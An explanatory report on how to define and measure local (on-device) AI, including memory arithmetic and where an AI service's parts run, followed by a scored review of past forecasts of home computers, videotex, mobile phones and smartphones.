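# What past forecasts of personal computing teach about forecasting local AI

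## What it means for AI to run locally

Local AI is artificial intelligence whose model runs on hardware the user controls, such as a phone, a laptop or a home server. Engineers also call it on-device AI. In most AI use today, a person types a question into an app, which sends it to a data centre. A company that owns or rents the machines there, called the provider, computes the answer and sends it back. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well small models do on personal hardware, notes that most questions to language models go to data centres.

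Some people expect this to change, as it did for computing in general. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that the computing a machine could do per watt doubled about every year and a half between 1946 and 2009. They argue that work moved from mainframes, the large shared computers of the time, to personal computers once a personal machine could meet its owner's needs on the power available to it. If they are right, work could likewise move to models on laptops without those models having to beat the best ones in data centres. People made many forecasts about home computers, the internet and smartphones while those technologies were spreading, and we can now check them against adoption figures.

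A forecaster of local AI has to predict how much AI use will be local and where anyone will be able to monitor that use. A provider can watch and stop what passes through its own machines, but a question to a model on someone's laptop need not leave the laptop.

### Weights, tokens and inference

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model does well on its examples. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Once training ends, anyone with a copy of the file and a machine with enough memory can run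 the model.

Running a model is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Software splits the question into tokens, and the computer uses the model's weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A 750-word answer takes about a thousand repetitions. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and those tokens take as much computation to produce as the ones in the answer.

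The loop is the same wherever it runs. When the question goes to a data centre, the app encrypts it and sends it over the internet. The app usually sends the earlier conversation too, because the weights do not change between questions and so do not store it. The provider's software may add its own instructions and check the text with a filter. Chips that already hold the weights then produce the answer, which streams back to the screen. The user's device does little except show text, so a cheap phone can use the most capable models on sale.

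On a laptop, a program loads the weights from the disk into memory, and the laptop's own processor does every round. This works with the network switched off. But the laptop has to hold the whole model in memory, and *AI's future is being split between device and cloud* (Mitchell, 2026) names memory as the biggest constraint on running useful models locally.

The arithmetic is simple enough to do on an envelope:

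memory in bytes ≈ number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often store weights at 16 bits each and can compress them to 4, usually with some loss of accuracy. gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's downloadable models, has about 120 billion weights, which take up about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Saad-Falcon and colleagues confirm that the model fits on an Apple machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, much more than an ordinary laptop has. Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, notes that the best versions of the new desktops and laptops designed for local AI all have 128 gigabytes, and that this kind of memory is expensive.

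### The five parts of an AI service

People rarely use a bare model. Bengio and colleagues separate the model from the system around it: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Asking whether such a system is local is therefore asking several questions at once. It helps to take the service apart into five pieces, each of which can sit on the user's device or somewhere else:

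- the weights, meaning the file itself;
- the inference, meaning the computation that turns a question into an answer;
- the agent software, the ordinary program that connects the model to tools such as a browser or a folder of files, so that it can carry out a task in many steps (in a plain chatbot, the chat program fills this place);
- the user's data, such as documents, messages and saved memories;
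- the logs, the stored record of what the user asked and what the model did.

Weights and inference are nearly always in the same place, because the chip running the model needs the weights at hand. The exception is when a person keeps the weights of an enormous model on a hard drive at home but sends every question to a data centre because the home machine cannot run it.

In the rest of this report, an AI service is local if its inference runs on the user's own hardware, wherever its other parts are.

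Claude Code shows how misleading the location of the other parts can be. It is a programming agent from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A user can install it on a laptop, but the model runs in a data centre. Suppose the user asks it to repair a failing test in a software project. The program sends the request to the model, which returns an instruction to read a certain file. The program reads the file from the laptop's disk and sends back the contents. The model then generates an edit, and the program makes it, runs the test and sends back the result. The exchange continues until the test passes. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that "Claude Code runs locally", and then that the program sends all prompts and model outputs over the network.

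Claude Science, a related product, also runs as an app on the user's computer, and it sends a request to the data centre every time the model responds. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data*, each request contains the conversation so far, the contents of any files the model has read, and the output of code and commands. A task of forty steps therefore takes at least forty requests, and the later ones tend to contain more data than the early ones.

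The program and the files are on the laptop, but inference happens in a data centre. The laptop also stores a plain-text transcript of the session for 30 days unless the user changes the setting, and the provider keeps its own record for a period that depends on the account. Anthropic also offers a web version, in which the agent software runs on Anthropic's machines, on a copy of the user's project. Although only the laptop version looks local, both versions send requests to a model in a data centre.

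OpenClaw, a free agent program that manages files, messages and errands from the user's own machine, can use a model on that machine or one on a provider's servers. *Where things live on disk*, a part of its documentation, states that not all data stays local. Sessions, memory files and settings do, but messages to a model provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI go to that provider's servers. If the user connects a model on the same machine, the prompts stay there. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, publishes instructions for this arrangement, in which no data leaves the machine unless the user adds an outside service. Many users will add one, such as WhatsApp or Slack, and the orders they give OpenClaw that way will pass through that service's servers. The foundation that maintains OpenClaw receives no prompts in either arrangement, but by default the program sends it a daily update check that includes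 version numbers and the type of processor.

| Part | Chatbot in a web browser | Claude Code on a laptop | OpenClaw with a local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Data centre | Data centre | User's machine |
| Inference | Data centre | Data centre | User's machine |
| Agent or chat software | Mostly data centre | Laptop | User's machine |
| User's data | Provider holds whatever the user types or uploads | Laptop, with copies of what the model reads going to the provider | User's machine |
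| Logs | Provider | Laptop and provider | User's machine, plus any chat service the user connects |

A growing number of products run AI both locally and remotely. Mitchell describes Apple's approach as one in which the operating system decides whether a task runs on the device or on Apple's servers, and the user does not manage models at all. Mitchell concludes that the company that controls the interface may also control this routing. Apple calls its servers a private cloud, but answers from them are not local, because the hardware belongs to Apple and not the user. Any count of local AI use therefore has to classify individual answers, since the same app or device can give both local and remote ones.

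### Open-weight models and local models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, while "local" refers to where a model runs. Writers often treat the two terms as the same, understandably, since almost all the models that hobbyists install at home are open-weight. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes openness as a spectrum, on which a developer can release or withhold code, data and weights separately. None of those choices determines which computer runs the model.

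A model can be available to download but too large to run locally. On November 5, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). By the formula above, its 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Even the 4-bit version needs about eleven times the memory of the 128-gigabyte machines that Ackerman describes. The Chinese technology journalist 问舟 gave the same two sizes and noted the gap between "downloadable" and "locally runnable" (*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026).

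The model does not use all its weights for every token. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which describes the previous version of the same size, the weights are divided into 896 groups called experts. Each token passes through only 16 of them, along with a few shared parts, for a total of 104 billion active weights. This greatly reduces the computing per token but does little to reduce the memory needed, since the next token may need a different 16. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say more generally that the power and time an answer takes depend on the active weights, while whether the model fits in memory depends on the total. NVIDIA's deployment guide, *Kimi-K3*, therefore lists 16 or 32 data-centre chips, depending on the type, for one running copy.

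Moonshot AI also sells access to Kimi K3 on its own servers, and a person who uses it that way is using an open-weight model but not local AI. Local AI can also be closed, as when a phone maker builds a small model into the operating system and never publishes the weights. News that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones is therefore weak evidence about what laptops can run. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, but the leading open-weight models are increasingly too large for any household to run, so the lag for models that fit on a personal machine has to be measured separately.

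"Decentralized AI" is an even broader term that also covers training or inference split across many machines over the internet. This report is about the narrower case of personal devices that each run a whole model for their owner.

### What to count, and when to call it niche or default

Forecasts of local AI tend to be hard to score. *Agents at the Edge* (Mainelli and Ma, 2026), a set of slides from the market research firm IDC, calls OpenClaw "niche for now" and predicts that "Hybrid AI will win in the end", meaning a mix of AI on devices and in data centres. Neither statement includes a quantity, a population or a date, so almost any outcome would fit them.

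There are four things one could count.

- Devices able to run a model. This is an installed base, the number of machines in people's hands, which analysts usually estimate from sales. It means little until somebody names the model, because a phone that runs a small one comfortably has no chance with gpt-oss-120b.
- People who use a local model. As a share of everyone, this is penetration, the measure most familiar from the history of home computers. Surveys can get at it, though people whose phone decides for them may not know the answer.
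- Questions answered locally, as a share of all the questions people put to AI.
- Tokens produced locally, as a share of all tokens, which can come out far lower than the share of questions because long agent tasks use so many.

Each of these can rise while the next one down stays flat. For example, Mainelli and Ma report that the installed base of devices with AI hardware grew, but the first wave of these devices "didn't shift much inference from the cloud".

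A fifth figure that often appears in the same discussions measures what local models could take over, rather than how much people use them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that small local models could successfully answer 88.7% of about a million questions, which came from real chats and reasoning tests and had no follow-ups. This is not the share of questions that local models answer now, and it doesn't show how many people would switch to them.

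The share of questions answered locally is the best single basis for the words "niche" and "default", because it is closest to what people mean by use. For a stated population and year, local AI is niche if it answers fewer than one in ten of the questions people ask AI. It is the default if it answers more than half, and if most of those local answers go to people who got the local model without choosing it. Anything else is in between, including cases where local AI answers more than half of questions but mostly for people who chose to install it. The cut-offs are conventions, and another forecaster might prefer one in twenty to one in ten, which is fine as long as the number is written down before the outcome is known.

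When a device and a data centre share a task, the question counts towards whichever ran the model that wrote the final answer. The token count will show how they divided the rest of the work. Requests that software makes automatically, such as when a phone summarises its own notifications, need a separate tally. Otherwise, a single operating-system update could make local AI appear to be the default even if nobody had changed where they ask their questions.

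## Home computers and the home internet, forecast and counted

The US Census Bureau began asking households about computers in 1984 and about the internet in 1997, so we can check old American forecasts of either against a survey. In the 2000 survey, described in *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (Newburger, 2001), interviewers asked whether there was "a personal computer or laptop in this household". A household counted as having internet access if at least one member used the internet at home. The computer question measures penetration, so it included machines that nobody had switched on for a year.

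Few forecasts from the early 1980s include both a number and a date. Blackford's *The Coming Year The Predictions Of Industry Leaders*, published in the magazine Compute! in 1983, reported that an Atari executive expected at least 29 million computers in American homes and offices by 1986. In *Personal computers in 1990*, Juliussen (1984) expected Americans to spend nearly $14 billion a year on home computers and their software by 1990. Reporters took two more forecasts from a 1982 study by the Institute for the Future, a research organisation in California. Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, reported that close to 40% of households could be using teletext, a one-way electronic information service, by the early 1990s. The New York Times, quoted in Poynter (2011), reported 40% for videotex, the two-way version, by the end of the century.

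The table shows these alongside the Census series. The household counts come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010).

| Year | Households with a computer | Households using the internet at home | What forecasters had expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8.2% (7.1 million) | Not asked | |
| 1986 | No survey | Not asked | At least 29 million computers in homes and offices (Atari executive, 1983) |
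| 1989 | 15.0% (14.1 million) | Not asked | |
| 1990 | No survey | Not asked | Home market of nearly $14 billion (Juliussen, 1984) |
| 1993 | 22.8% (22.5 million) | Not asked | Teletext in close to 40% of households by about this time (Institute for the Future, 1982) |
| 1997 | 36.6% (37.4 million) | 18.0% | |
| 2000 | 51.0% (53.7 million) | 41.5% | Two-way videotex in 40% of households (Institute for the Future, 1982) |
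| 2003 | 61.8% (69.9 million) | 54.7% | |

The computer series ends in 2003 because the Bureau had dropped the question by its next survey, in 2007. Home internet use kept rising and reached 68.7% in 2009.

### Forecasts from the boom

The Atari executive, whom Blackford identifies as Cavalier, spoke when some computers cost less than $100. Cavalier said that people had bought 2.5 million computers by the end of 1982 and would buy another seven to nine million in 1983. Blackford then calculated that 29 million machines would amount to close to one computer for every two of the country's roughly 60 million families.

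The forecast for 1983 is the easiest to check. *Information Technologies in the Home*, a 1984 essay by Baer, reprints sales figures from the Yankee Group, a market research firm. The firm counted 2.8 million home machines sold by the end of 1982, close enough to Cavalier's figure that Cavalier and the firm were probably counting the same thing. For 1983 it counted 5.1 million. Cavalier, whose company was selling the machines, made the 1983 forecast when the year was already half over, and it was still more than a third too high.

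The 29 million figure is harder to check because it includes computers in offices, which the Census survey does not count. Interpolating linearly between the 1984 and 1989 surveys gives about 10 million households with a computer in 1986. Cavalier could still have been right if offices and second machines at home made up the other 19 million. But Blackford took the figure to mean that nearly half of all families had a computer, which was too high by a factor of more than four.

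Juliussen worked with Future Computing, a firm that analysed the personal computer industry. The firm estimated that American customers spent $2.5 billion on home computer hardware and software in 1983, so the forecast of nearly $14 billion in 1990 meant growth of about 28% a year for seven years. Juliussen expected this growth because by 1990 a basic home computer would cost $300 to $400 and would very commonly have a modem. People would use it for banking, electronic mail and videotex, and these uses would make it a "need", where in 1984 it was mainly a "want".

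It did not happen by 1990. TWICE, a consumer electronics trade magazine, reported at the end of the 1990s that home computer sales were a little over $16 billion a year, four times the 1990 figure. That puts 1990 at roughly $4 billion. Unlike the forecast, this measure counts only the machines' factory value, without software or the shop's margin, but doubling it to allow for both would still give only $8 billion. The price forecast failed too. When IBM returned to the home market in June 1990, its new machine cost between $1,000 and $2,000, according to the Roanoke Times (1990).

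### Machines sold and households with a machine

Even without forecasting, people could be badly wrong about how many homes had a computer in 1984. The Yankee Group put the installed base at about 12.4 million machines, while the Census percentage implies that about 7.1 million households had a computer. Using the Yankee Group's figure as the number of homes with a computer would have given an estimate 74% too high.

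The Yankee Group's figures, in thousands of machines, show how it reached its total:

| Year | Low-end machines | Medium and high-end machines | All sales that year | "Installed base" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 25 | 119 | 144 | 144 |
| 1981 | 60 | 300 | 360 | 504 |
| 1982 | 1,940 | 321 | 2,261 | 2,765 |
| 1983 | 3,545 | 1,540 | 5,085 | 7,850 |
| 1984 (estimate) | 685 | 3,910 | 4,595 | 12,446 |

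The last column is a running total of sales. The firm did not subtract computers that broke or that their owners replaced. Baer's essay also reports home computers in 9% of households in 1983, about the share you would get if each of the 7.85 million machines were in a different household. The Census survey found computers in fewer households a year later.

Timing explains part of the gap. The Yankee Group published its 1984 figure in May as an estimate for the whole year, while the Census interviews took place in October, before the Christmas sales. But the running total had already passed 7.1 million by the end of 1983, so there must be other causes. Some households had several machines. A 1990s editorial in TWICE blamed the slow growth of penetration at that time on hobbyists who bought each new model and kept the older ones as spares. Some machines that the firm counted as home sales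 may also have ended up in schools or small businesses.

The cheapest machines are probably the main reason the 12.4 million count is higher than the Census figure. About 6.3 million of those machines were low-end models with less than 64 kilobytes of memory, nearly all sold in 1982 and 1983. A family with a $100 computer at the back of a closet might well have told the interviewer that it had none. The medium and high-end machines alone total 6.2 million, not far from the Census figure. This is only suggestive, because the survey did not ask about types of machine.

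Daily use was lower still. D'Ignazio (1985) wrote in *The Home Computer Revolution*, an April column in Compute!, that five million homes had computers but only a minority used them daily. He cites no survey, and the Census figure is higher, at 7.1 million households. But if only a minority of those households used their computers daily, that would still be fewer than 3.6 million, against an installed base of 12.4 million.

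Private estimates of home computer ownership remained higher than the Census Bureau's for years. An electronics industry association found a computer in about 18% of homes in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Market for Personal Computers Keeps Expanding Away From Home*. *My View*, a column in Compute!, put ownership at one household in five in 1989, and the research firm Dataquest gave the same figure in 1990. Link Resources, another research firm, told COMPUTE! (1991) that it was one in four. The Census Bureau found 15.0% in 1989, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer ownership up sharply in the 1990s* (1999) also gives 15% for 1990. A forecast of 20% for 1990 would have been right by Dataquest's count and a third too high by the government's, which is a good reason for forecasters to specify whose count they are predicting.

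### The home computer pronounced dead

By the winter of 1984–85, D'Ignazio was describing a "genuine backlash" in which newspapers, radio and television called the home computer revolution a fluke. Critics complained that computers were too difficult and too expensive for a mass market, and that nobody had a compelling reason to own one. D'Ignazio agreed with much of this. The column describes three waves of excitement as false starts: one after the first computer kit in 1975, one after the Apple II and its rivals in 1977, and one in the early 1980s. Thornburg, in *Computers And Society*, another Compute! column, answered that the industry could hardly be dying when it "hasn't even started yet".

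John Walker of the software company Autodesk wrote Fourmilab's *The Computer Revolution* during an industry slump. He recalls that almost anyone in the business in the 1960s, if told that computing power would become ten thousand times cheaper, would have predicted a computer or more in every home for writing, shopping and banking. The price had fallen that far, and nearly every family could afford such a machine, but Walker was puzzled that "they aren't selling."

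A Yankee Group survey that Baer reprints helps to explain why. Of the people considering a computer in 1983, 53% had home budgeting in mind, but only 27% of actual buyers gave it as a use. For games the figures were 21% and 41%, and for programming 12% and 35%. In 1990 the Roanoke Times recalled that pen and paper had turned out to be just as easy for balancing a chequebook or writing a letter, and that thousands of machines had gone into garages and closets. A technology's makers often misjudge what people will use it for. *Taking apart the roads ahead*, an essay on the history of such predictions, notes that American telephone companies were irritated when women used the telephone for social conversation, until the companies saw how profitable it was.

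The critics were right about what people did with their computers, but "fluke" was a poor forecast. Between 1984 and 1989, when conventional wisdom held that the home market was dead, the number of households with a computer doubled from 7.1 to 14.1 million. The Wall Street Journal's *Proportion of Households with Computers Hits 15%* (1991) reported that many adults and children still spent much of their computer time on video games.

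Forecasters then made the opposite mistake and predicted too little growth. In *Homing In*, a September 1992 Los Angeles Times article, the analyst Tim Bajarin said this was "still not the home computer market that people thought would develop in the 1980s" and that the application that would bring the computer into the home "was never invented". Most analysts expected gradual growth with no boom. The share of homes with a computer had been rising by about two percentage points a year, but it rose by about three and a half points a year from 1993 to 1997 and by nearly five from 1997 to 2000.

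The internet accounts for some of this, but perhaps less than people now assume. More than a third of all households had bought a computer by 1997, but fewer than half of those used the internet at home, Newburger notes. *Homing In* describes other motives for buying a computer in 1992. A San Francisco city employee had just paid more than $2,000 for one because she wanted her nine-year-old daughter to know how to use it, and because she already used one at work. The article's analysts had concluded that home computing was an extension of school and the office. Home internet use became usual among households with a computer only between 1997 and 2000, when the share online rose to more than four in five.

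D'Ignazio partly predicted this in the 1985 column, arguing that most people would not want a home computer until it connected to a universal network for shopping, banking, messages and entertainment. D'Ignazio also expected the network to run over satellites, and the computer, television, telephone and stereo to merge into one box. Households bought ordinary desktop computers instead, and tens of millions did so before going online. But the Census did not find a computer in most homes until 2000, after the network had arrived.

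### Videotex in 40% of households

The best-known numerical forecast in the Institute for the Future's study, *Teletext and Videotex in the United States*, came true. The US National Science Foundation commissioned the study for $226,000, according to the Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex interest remains high* (1982). Tydeman, Lipinski and their colleagues wrote it when ARPANET, the internet's ancestor, had fewer than 300 host computers.

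Videotex sent pages of text and simple graphics over a telephone line or cable to a television or a special terminal, and the user could send choices and orders back. Teletext only sent pages out. According to AJR, a journalism magazine, online services for computer owners already existed, but nearly everyone expected the television to be the display of the future. In principle, then, the more than 98% of households with a television or a telephone were all potential customers. The study predicted that the speed of adoption would depend above all on advertisers, who could lower the price for subscribers by paying for part of the service. For comparison, television had taken 16 years to reach 90% of households.

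The forecast also described life in 1998. People would do much of their work at a terminal at home, order goods that factories then made on demand, and form friendships through the network around shared interests. Voters might band together behind hundreds of different slates of candidates, ending the two-party system. The forecast included a warning that the services would carry "a stream of information out of the home" about what its occupants liked and did.

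Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* compares these passages with what followed. It credits the study with foreseeing electronic banking, music on demand, personalised news and concerns about privacy, and lists electronic voting, the end of the two-party system and automatic grocery orders among the misses. Working from home took much longer to spread than enthusiasts expected. In 1984, Baer noted that the large predicted shifts to home working had not happened, and quoted an estimate of 20,000 to 100,000 telecommuters nationwide. Baer attributed this to forecasters treating home and office as alternatives, when most employees wanted some of each.

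Videotex failed quickly. The newspaper company Knight-Ridder and AT&T launched Viewtron in 1983, and Times Mirror, another newspaper company, launched Gateway in 1984. Both services closed in 1986. Poynter blames expensive technology and an audience that was not ready for online news. Pew Research Center puts more weight on slow speeds and the lack of common standards. Standards were already in dispute in 1982. The Library Systems Newsletter reported that at a New York conference that year, supporters of the British format wanted the market to choose a standard, while most others wanted regulators to set two or three so that companies could stop worrying about building equipment that nobody could use.

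In 2000, 41.5% of American households used the internet at home. Whether the 40% forecast was correct depends on what "videotex" means. If it means pages from a large company on a television or terminal, the forecast was almost completely wrong. But the study also used the word for "the class of systems that provide electronic information to the home", including CompuServe and The Source, two services for people with computers. The internet easily fits that definition. The Technium's *The Binding Uncertainty of the Present*, which tried to grade the study thirty years later, settled on "KINDA". It objected that "two-way" in 1982 meant communication between a household and a big content company, while the main development of the 1990s was millions of people communicating with each other.

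The content of the forecast is also in some doubt. Walton reported nearly the same percentage in the same month as the New York Times, but for a different service and an earlier date, teletext by the early 1990s. There may have been two separate forecasts, or one of the reporters may have confused the details. If Walton's version is right, the forecast failed, because teletext never became widely used in the United States either.

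In the New York Times version, the study got the number right but the design wrong. How much that mattered depended on who was relying on it. A legislator who read the study in 1982 and began preparing for homes that send out data about their occupants would have had the scale and the date about right. But the study would have misled Knight-Ridder and Times Mirror, which needed to know what people would connect to, and with what. Similarly, a forecast that local AI will answer half of all questions by 2035 could come true through something that phone makers build in, after every product the forecaster had in mind has failed.

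### What the sceptics meant

The most famous bad forecast about home computers is attributed to Ken Olsen, the head of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a large computer maker. In 1977 Olsen supposedly told a meeting in Boston that there was no reason for any individual to have a computer at home. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, found no 1977 source for the sentence. A 1984 book of mistaken expert opinions popularized it, and the book's footnote leads to a 1982 interview with David Ahl. Ahl had once proposed that DEC sell personal computers, and remembered Olsen telling an internal committee that people had no reason to want one at home.

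Olsen gave a different account. In a conversation in 2000 he called the usual interpretation ridiculous, since DEC was making small computers and his wife and son used some at home. He said he had objected to a computer that ran every detail of the household, so that anyone who took something from the refrigerator at night would have to report it or upset the machine's meal plans. Snopes, the fact-checking site, accepts this and classes the quotation as a legend. The evidence is weaker than that classification suggests, because both men were speaking years afterwards and each had a reason to remember it his way.

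If Olsen did mean the computer that runs the house, he was right for a long time. Tom Forester, a writer on technology and society, made a similar point in a 1992 article that Elon University quotes in its collection of old predictions. He wrote that builders in the United States and Europe had put up one automated "home of the future" after another, and that these had mostly "left consumers cold". He also argued that the evidence did not support the idea that computers and telecommunications would dramatically change economic and social life at home, but that argument held up for only a few years. Snopes found that another famous blunder, a much-shared picture of a room-sized "home computer" that the RAND Corporation supposedly designed in 1954, was an entry in an image-editing contest, made from a photograph of a submarine control room.

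Two well-known doubts about the internet date from 1995, before the Census Bureau began asking about it. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and early internet user, wrote in Newsweek in February that people would not do much of their shopping or newspaper reading online. Much of the essay fairly described the network of the time, which had masses of unedited text and no trustworthy way to send money. Stoll was wrong to treat those faults as permanent, but his forecast about shopping took a long time to look clearly wrong. Thirty years after the videotex study, The Technium could still describe online sales as huge but smaller than sales in physical shops.

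Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, made a bolder forecast that December, predicting in the trade paper InfoWorld that the internet would collapse catastrophically in 1996. He feared overload, an understandable worry because traffic was growing very fast. The network did not collapse, and in 1997 Metcalfe put the column in a blender and ate it in front of a conference audience. His forecast named an event and a year, so anyone could check it, unlike the forecasts of Stoll or the critics of 1985.

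### Whether the experts guessed too low or too high

*Predicting the market evolution of computers* (Schnaars and Carvalho, 2004) reviewed published forecasts from the mid-1940s to 1964, when computers were large machines for governments and companies. It tested two hypotheses, that nobody foresaw the computer's potential, as quotations like Olsen's suggest, and that most market forecasts are far too optimistic. It concluded that experts failed to see how computers would change people's lives only in the years before 1950. After that, expectations soared, but the forecasts were not badly wrong because sales soared too.

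The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* divides the period into a pessimistic phase in the 1940s, a wildly optimistic one in the 1950s and a realistic one from 1958. It opens with the remark about a world market for "about five computers" that people attribute to Thomas Watson of IBM, and argues that the remark has given a misleading picture of what experts thought.

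Forecasts of home computers followed a similar pattern in a different order. Cavalier and Juliussen guessed too high in 1983 and 1984, and the critics of 1985 and the analysts of 1992 guessed too low. Because home computers eventually succeeded, the optimists now seem more accurate than their dates and dollar figures were. Schnaars and Carvalho's result has the same weakness, since they studied a product that succeeded. The IT History Society points out that wildly optimistic forecasts are wrong for most kinds of product. It gives the example of AT&T, which greatly overestimated demand for its Picturephone, a telephone with a screen.

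## Mobile phones and smartphones, forecast and counted

AT&T is better known for underestimating the mobile phone than for overestimating the Picturephone. In the usual version of the story, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T around 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile subscribers by 2000, and AT&T gave up on the business. The country had 109 million by then, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 120.

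### Who forecast 900,000 subscribers

The story goes back at least to August 1993, when AT&T agreed to buy McCaw Cellular, the country's largest mobile operator. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* reported that a consultant's study with this figure had "apparently" persuaded AT&T executives in the early 1980s to play down the technology. The article does not name the consultant. A company history, WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*, instead attributes the figure to a projection that AT&T filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio frequencies, and that McCaw Cellular's founder, Craig McCaw, came across in 1981. Both accounts could be right if AT&T filed the consultant's number. Some retellings, including WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, name McKinsey and the year 1980, and a newsletter called So What? presents the figure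 as a worldwide forecast.

So AT&T or someone working for it probably did produce the number, but there is little evidence that McKinsey was involved. Another forecast from the time makes such a low figure believable. In November 1980 the magazine Electronic Business printed a Motorola projection of 207,399 phones in ten large American markets by 2000. Time's *Shocker*, which rediscovered the article, says it is unclear whether this meant sales or subscribers. Even if those ten markets had only a quarter of the country's users in 2000, Motorola's figure was too low by a factor of about 130.

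The claim that the forecast drove AT&T out of the business is harder to believe. Davis reports in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, a case study from the late 1980s, that AT&T had been asking the FCC for frequencies since before 1958. In 1979 AT&T offered to build 35 systems covering 70 cities within five years, and it later set up a subsidiary to run them nationwide. The antitrust settlement that broke up AT&T in 1984 classed cellular as a local service and so gave the subsidiary's business to the new regional telephone companies. Davis had help from people who had worked on AT&T's system, so the account may favor the company. A pessimistic forecast could still explain why AT&T did not fight harder to keep cellular.

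McCaw took the same figure as a reason to invest. Although it was far too low, it was high enough to show that licences were cheap. In the early 1980s, licences cost about $4.50 for each person in the area they covered, and McCaw used AT&T's data to convince banks that they were worth far more. By 1989 his company was paying $350 a person.

### Price, weight and coverage

AT&T had better evidence about demand than the 900,000 story suggests. From 1979 to 1983 it ran a trial in Chicago with 2,000 customers, partly to learn how many businesses would subscribe at different prices. According to Davis, the trial led to a conventional estimate that 2% of the population would eventually want the service. That was about 4.6 million people, five times the 900,000 figure but still far below the roughly 39% of the population that subscribed in 2000.

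The trial measured demand for a telephone installed in a car. RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999) reports that when a garbage truck came for a dumpster full of discarded trial phones, the weight lifted the truck's wheels off the ground. In Canada in 1985, a phone that owners could carry away from the car was the size of a very large lunch bucket and cost $2,500. BRG's *Nervous System* puts the first commercial handset at just under $4,000, plus about $3,000 for set-up. The industry started with a few hundred cell sites (the radio stations that connect calls). Customers who travelled to another city had to learn a different procedure for making calls there.

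For that product, 2% may have been a reasonable guess. A forecaster who assumed the product would stay the same would have missed how each improvement led to the next. More subscribers let makers produce phones more cheaply, and the operators' revenue paid for more cell sites, which made a phone worth having in more places. By 1998 there were 60,000 sites. Competition was also hard to judge in advance. AT&T estimated that the FCC's decisions to give each system fewer frequencies and allow two systems per city would help raise the cost per user from about $650 to $1,600, not counting the phone. That may have been right for the equipment of that period, but Time lists competition among the main things that the forecasters of 1980 failed to foresee.

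In January 1991 AT&T published a survey about a different product, a very small wireless phone that would work almost anywhere. It estimated from interviews with more than 1,000 people that over half of American households would be interested once such services had been widely available for ten years. The survey measured interest rather than subscriptions, and AT&T had screened the people it interviewed. Still, the estimate was much closer to what happened than 2% was, and the product it described was much closer to the phone people eventually bought.

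Industry watchers knew in 1993 that earlier forecasts of mobile phone subscribers had been too low, but their new forecasts were also too low. According to RCR Wireless, they joked about the old estimates when the United States had about 13 million subscribers, while publishing new ones such as 25 million by 1997. Another RCR Wireless article gives a 1993 projection of 36 million for the end of 1997. The actual number was 57 million.

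AT&T's Picturephone forecast was too high, so forecasts for new telephone services should not be raised as a rule. The IT History Society does not give figures for the Picturephone forecast. One likely reason for the difference is that the first mobile subscriber could call every telephone in the country, while a Picturephone was useful only for seeing people who also had one, so its first buyers got very little for their money.

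### The iPhone and Windows Phone

Early judgements of the iPhone rarely included a number. In October 2006, three months before Apple announced it, Fortune's *Three reasons an iPhone could actually suck* argued that Apple might be unable to sell a phone on its own terms, because American operators subsidised each phone by $250 to $300 and so handled most of the marketing and distribution. When the iPhone appeared, Sony Ericsson and another established phone maker told RCR Wireless that it validated their own work. The analyst Avi Greengart agreed, but said they had better be sure it "validates and doesn't obliterate."

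Greengart's warning proved sound. According to a table from the University of North Dakota, the iPhone's operating system rose from 2.7% of smartphone sales in 2007 to 18.9% in 2011. Symbian, the system on Nokia's smartphones, fell from 63.5% to 18.7%, and Android, Google's system, rose from zero to 46.4%.

In early 2011 Nokia agreed to replace Symbian with Microsoft's Windows Phone. IDC and Gartner, another market research firm, then published forecasts for 2015 that we can score. MSPoweruser's *IDC Expects Windows Phone To Be No.2 Smartphone OS By 2015* reprinted IDC's March figures, and Mobile World Live printed Gartner's April figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011* (2011) and TWICE reported IDC's June revision.

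| | IDC, March 2011 | Gartner, April 2011 | IDC, June 2011 | Sales counted in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All smartphones | | 1.1 billion | 982 million | 1.42 billion |
| Android | 45.4% | 48.8% | About 43% | 81.5% |
| Windows | 20.9% | 19.5% | 20.3% | 1.9% |
| Apple | 15.3% | 17.2% | 16.9% | 15.9% |
| BlackBerry | 13.7% | 11.1% | | 0.3% |

The total of 1.1 billion is from InformationWeek's *Windows Phone To Be Second By 2015*. The last column uses Gartner's counts of sales to customers. Gartner (2016) gives the year's total and Apple's share, and the other shares come from adding up the four quarters. IDC forecast shipments to shops rather than sales to customers, but the two measures were nearly equal in 2015.

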